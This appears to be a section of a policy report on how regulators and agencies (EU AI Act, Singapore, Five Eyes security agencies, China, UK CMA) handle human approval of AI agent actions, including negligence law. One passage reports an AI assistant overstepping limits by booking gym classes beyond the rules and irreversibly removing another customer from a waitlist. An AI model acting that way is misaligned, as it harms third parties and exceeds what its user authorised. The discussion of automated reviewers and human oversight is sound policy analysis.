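The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before Auto-GPT, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its article on human oversight covers only high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or judges whether someone can repay a loan. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, its context and its level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

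- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

None of these means approving an action before it happens. A company could arguably comply by having someone watch the system and stop it if necessary, which is close to the observer role on Feng and colleagues' scale. Whether that oversight would be effective depends on the action. If a recruitment agent can send a rejection letter in a second, the person watching can't stop it in time, and the duty to match oversight to autonomy might require approval in advance.

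The EU's legislators required human approval in one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The EU could have required a similar fixed human checkpoint for other high-risk systems, but chose not to.

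The mention of automation bias shows that the drafters anticipated something like approval fatigue. Their remedy is fairly weak, since the provider only has to enable people to stay aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the division of responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems as asymmetric. Article 14 is also most concerned with systems that advise a person who then decides. That person may still have time to reconsider bad advice, but an agent may already have acted by the time anyone reconsiders.

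### What the Act leaves open for a coding or browser agent

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them. It adds that the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents is "only preliminary".

But not every agent that falls under the Act is high-risk. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, what it does and whose rights it affects. They classify an agent that screens CVs as high-risk. For coding agents, they list only transparency rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which matters if the code ends up in such a product.

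By the same reasoning, a browser agent that buys train tickets for its user is probably not high-risk, while one that a company sells for screening job applications would be. An employer that turns a general browser agent into a recruitment tool can itself take on the provider's duties.

For an ordinary coding agent, the Act lets the maker decide whether the agent asks before deleting a folder, whether a second model can answer in the user's place, which mode is the default, and whether the user can switch every check off. The transparency rules, in force since August 2026, concern telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. A model's autonomy and tool use can also help bring it under the Act's rules for models with systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks of agentic use, but the rules don't list actions that need approval.

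Article 14 of the Act would matter much more to a high-risk agent. It requires oversight by "natural persons", so a reviewing model could support that oversight but not replace it.

Under an amendment made in July 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, twelve days before auto mode became the starting mode for individual and team users of Claude Code. The delay probably did not affect that change, because an ordinary coding agent would not have counted as high-risk. But it gives makers of recruitment and credit agents another sixteen months to establish habits before the duties begin.

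Practice could also still affect what Article 14 means. Parliament and the member states settled the principle before the products existed, but European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that will turn phrases such as "effective oversight" into specifications, and they can look at how agents already operate. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the draft on human oversight had not yet reached public consultation, and the bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year.

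### Security agencies and high-impact actions

The clearest official call for human approval came on 1 May 2026, when CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from cyber security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It varies the approval with the stakes:

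- **Moderate stakes.** Other agents can approve the action.
- **High stakes.** A person must approve it, in addition to the agents.

The agencies want human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

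The agencies' advice on moderate stakes resembles automatic review, which Anthropic had released as a preview five weeks earlier and OpenAI more recently. The agencies don't cite either product, and dividing a sensitive task between several parties is an old security principle, so the timing is weak evidence that they were following the companies.

The guidance and the later default differ on high-stakes actions. Auto mode blocks some destructive actions, but it lets a model decide on most commands that use the network, and Anthropic recommends, but does not require, human review of high-stakes changes. A company that strictly followed the agencies' advice would need to add its own rules to force an approval prompt.

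It is also unclear who decides under automatic review. Anthropic writes the list of what to block, as the agencies would want, but a model interprets the list each time. If that model is part of the "agentic AI system", the company has delegated part of the decision to the system.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not undo. Australia's cyber security centre responded by reminding people to use AI with care, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had asked for the booking but had not approved the method, so this is a small example of the overstepping that Zhang and colleagues measured.

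The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* for Australian government agencies accepts oversight with a person either "in the loop" or supervising "on the loop", as with many air defence systems. It also advises agencies to enable people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes the addendum as best-practice guidance, so the addendum officially approves the supervisory role without requiring it.

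In October 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a blog series by the US agency NIST on agent identity, authentication (establishing which agent is making a request) and authorization (determining what it may access). The joint guidance recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and that systems refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. Such controls restrict an agent's agency, in Feng and colleagues' sense, and make its actions easier to trace, but they don't determine how often it asks a person. A blog post is also not a standard, so this work has not yet produced a formal rule on autonomy.

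### Singapore records what companies do

Singapore published its framework for agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that want to deploy agents responsibly. The revised version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is voluntary and came out in May after more than 60 companies had commented.

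The framework recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. Unusual behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as normal, can also trigger a checkpoint. The authority considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. The framework describes four degrees of human involvement, citing Feng and colleagues' scale, but does not prescribe a particular degree.

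This is the best evidence that product practice shaped an official text, because the authority openly set out to collect best practices from companies. One of its models of meaningful oversight is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy reads files freely but asks before editing them, running shell commands or using the network. Approval for edits lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. Claude Code's Manual mode has nearly the same approval categories and durations.

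The authority therefore endorsed the older ask-first arrangement, including permanent approvals, three months before Anthropic moved away from it as a default. It also endorsed an improvement that lets CodeBuddy ask again if a command the user has already allowed looks suspicious. This would catch some of what a broad allow rule lets through.

IMDA's more original advice is to check the human reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean they are approving actions without properly checking them. By that measure, the high approval rates for Claude Code and Kiro would be a warning, though a low rejection rate is weak evidence of this when most requests are harmless.

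### Three classes of decision in China

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese authorities, including the internet regulator, jointly issued Implementation Opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines. They set goals for officials and industry, and most of the detailed duties would have to come from later measures.

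The sixth clause, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. Coding agents already sort actions in a similar way, with deny, ask and allow rules. But the clause does not assign any action to a class, so deleting a folder, for example, could belong in any of the three.

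Under the Opinions, regulators are to decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors, and can require registration, testing and product recalls there. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and self-regulation. Tencent and its rivals would therefore set most of the limits for an ordinary office agent, at least for now.

In China, agent products came first. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026), an official cited the phone assistants and cloud-based agents that had emerged in recent years as part of the background. An earlier industry text, the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), took effect that October.

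The government wants agents to be widely adopted, which gives it its own reason not to demand constant approval. PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that, according to the financial outlet Caixin, the Opinions support a national target of over 70% uptake of new smart devices and agents by 2027.

### Old consumer law for new agents in Britain

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a different approach in March 2026. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, but does not require a person to approve each refund or message. The guidance advises businesses to train their agents to respect consumer law, to check the agents' work regularly and to correct problems quickly, according to the summary in Lewis Silkin's *Agentic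 AI and consumer law* (2026).

The guidance is "not on a statutory footing", according to Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers*, but the law behind it is binding. Ashurst's *Free agent?* says the authority can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover.

This fits the rival explanation that existing law had already set the limits, but only for outcomes. A shop may let its agent settle every complaint unaided, but it is liable if the agent misleads customers. To avoid a fine, the shop may well add human checks, particularly for vulnerable customers, but it chooses where to put them. Businesses were already cautious before the guidance was published. The CMA's companion paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), found that they were mostly using agents in limited and controlled ways, and that early shopping agents took simple actions with the user's confirmation.

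### Which came first

| Rule and date | Binding or voluntary | Whom it covers | Approval requirement or autonomy level | Before or after the matching product practice |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024; applies from December 2027) | Binding | High-risk systems | No fixed level; two people must confirm certain biometric matches | Before commercial coding agents and automatic review |
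| Singapore's framework (January 2026, revised in May) | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Human approval at significant checkpoints; no fixed level | After ask-first defaults; first version before automatic review |
| UK consumer guidance (March 2026) | Voluntary guidance on binding law | Businesses whose agents deal with consumers | Neither | After businesses began using agents, though the law is older |
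| Joint security guidance (May 2026) | Voluntary | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Human approval for high-impact actions; approval by other agents for moderate stakes | After automatic review appeared, before it became a default |
| China's Opinions (May 2026) | Policy guidance, with binding measures possible in sensitive sectors | Agent developers, platforms and regulators | Three classes of decision, with no actions assigned to them | After agent products, before automatic review became a default |
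| US incident practices (October 2026) | Voluntary | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Neither | After the main incidents |

Official advice came after some deployment practices and before others. Coding agents requested approval before any government recommended it for agents specifically. But by the time Anthropic made automatic review the default in August, six agencies had advised human approval for high-impact actions, and Singapore had published similar advice twice.

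The advice doesn't seem to have stopped anyone. It was voluntary, and it allowed agents to approve one another's less serious actions. A binding duty can have more effect, as HIPAA did on Claude Code's starting mode.

### How a custom becomes a duty

A company can have a legal duty to take a precaution even if no legislature has required it. In negligence law, an injured person must usually show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm. Industry custom is evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a firm that takes a precaution common in its industry is easier to defend than one that doesn't. Once courts have held a few firms liable for omitting the precaution, lawyers and insurers have reason to treat it as compulsory. Unlike customary international law, this process doesn't depend on what states believe the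 law to be.

Custom doesn't settle the question, though. The standard American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges that two tugs were towing up the east coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

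Suppose now that a retailer leaves Claude Code in auto mode, and the agent deletes order records that belong to the retailer's business customers. The customers sue. The retailer could argue that:

- it used the maker's default, which the maker had presented as safer than manual approval
- the other large coding agents offer similar reviewers
- in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

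These points are reasonable, but the customers would have answers. Automatic review was not the default in Codex or Kiro, so it was not a universal custom. Anthropic advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the security agencies had said a person should approve the deletion of critical records. Voluntary guidance doesn't bind the retailer, but a court may consider it as evidence of what a careful firm would do. The customers could also argue that backups, or an account without permission to delete, would have prevented the loss no matter who approved the command.

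Customers who based their claim only on the missing human approval would have trouble proving causation. The retailer could point out that 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so an approval prompt might have changed nothing. An argument about backups avoids this problem. The customers' claim might also fail because courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss.

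Hand later expressed the test as a comparison, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

An example with invented numbers shows why negligence law is more likely to lead to checkpoints for a few serious actions than to approval of everything. Suppose a type of command on a live database has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss that the automatic reviewer misses, an expected loss of $100 per command. If an engineer's check costs $10 and would catch half of these errors, it prevents $50 of expected loss, and skipping it looks careless. If she would catch only 14%, as the testers did, the check prevents $14 and is barely worth requiring. If the command could destroy at most $1,000 of work, the expected loss is ten cents,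 and a court would have little reason to require the check.

*The T.J. Hooper* poses a greater legal risk to people who use bypass mode. An automatic reviewer is now cheap and available, much as a radio receiver was in 1928. A firm that ran an agent on an ordinary laptop with no check could not safely defend itself by saying that many others did the same.

If the retailer loses only its own data, its claim against the agent's maker will depend mostly on their contract, and software contracts commonly limit what a customer can recover. IMDA advises organisations to agree in advance with outside suppliers on who is responsible for what, including security, performance and data protection. If the terms leave gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether the deployment is worth the risk.

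Certification could eventually give courts a clearer benchmark than custom. The Chinese Opinions, in Geopolitechs' translation, encourage third-party testing of agents and mutual recognition of the certificates. In the EU, a system that follows the official harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. A certificate would show that an agent met a standard when tested, which may not help much if the maker later changes the default in a software update.

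### Should the law require approval?

In February 2026, Anthropic advised policymakers to focus on effective monitoring instead of requiring approval of every action. It based this advice partly on data from business customers who build agents on its models. People were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic suggested that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Agents can also limit themselves; Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

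This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but no rule in the table does that. Even the strictest guidance recommends approval only for high-impact actions, so the important dispute is whether a short list of actions should have fixed checkpoints.

Anthropic's own data suggest that such a list would rarely interrupt users. Only 0.8% of the almost one million actions in its sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a rule that covered just those would produce about one prompt for every 125 actions. This is a rough estimate, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not tell whether some of them were real or part of a test.

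Fixed checkpoints also work for actions that can't be undone, where monitoring doesn't. Someone watching an agent can correct clumsy code a minute later, but can't recall an email. Checkpoints also don't depend on the agent noticing its own uncertainty, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments. A regulator can easily check whether a product asks before making a payment, but would find it much harder to establish whether a user could really have intervened.

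The main weakness of fixed checkpoints is that the person answering them can miss a dangerous command. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. The software also has to recognize an irreversible action before it runs, even inside a script. A list in a statute would be slow to change as agents gained new abilities.

Programming also made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample. Anthropic acknowledges that people can test software relatively easily, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take as much expertise as doing it. Supervision that suits programmers could therefore be a poor model for a hospital, and a law designed for hospitals could burden programmers for little benefit.

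The case for requiring approval of every action is weak. Requiring it only for a few irreversible, high-impact actions is easier to defend, if people refuse the bad ones often enough. Singapore's framework suggests short requests that make the risk clear, with a written justification for the most serious decisions. A government could test this design before making it law by showing people one such request for a dangerous action during a long session and counting how many refuse it.
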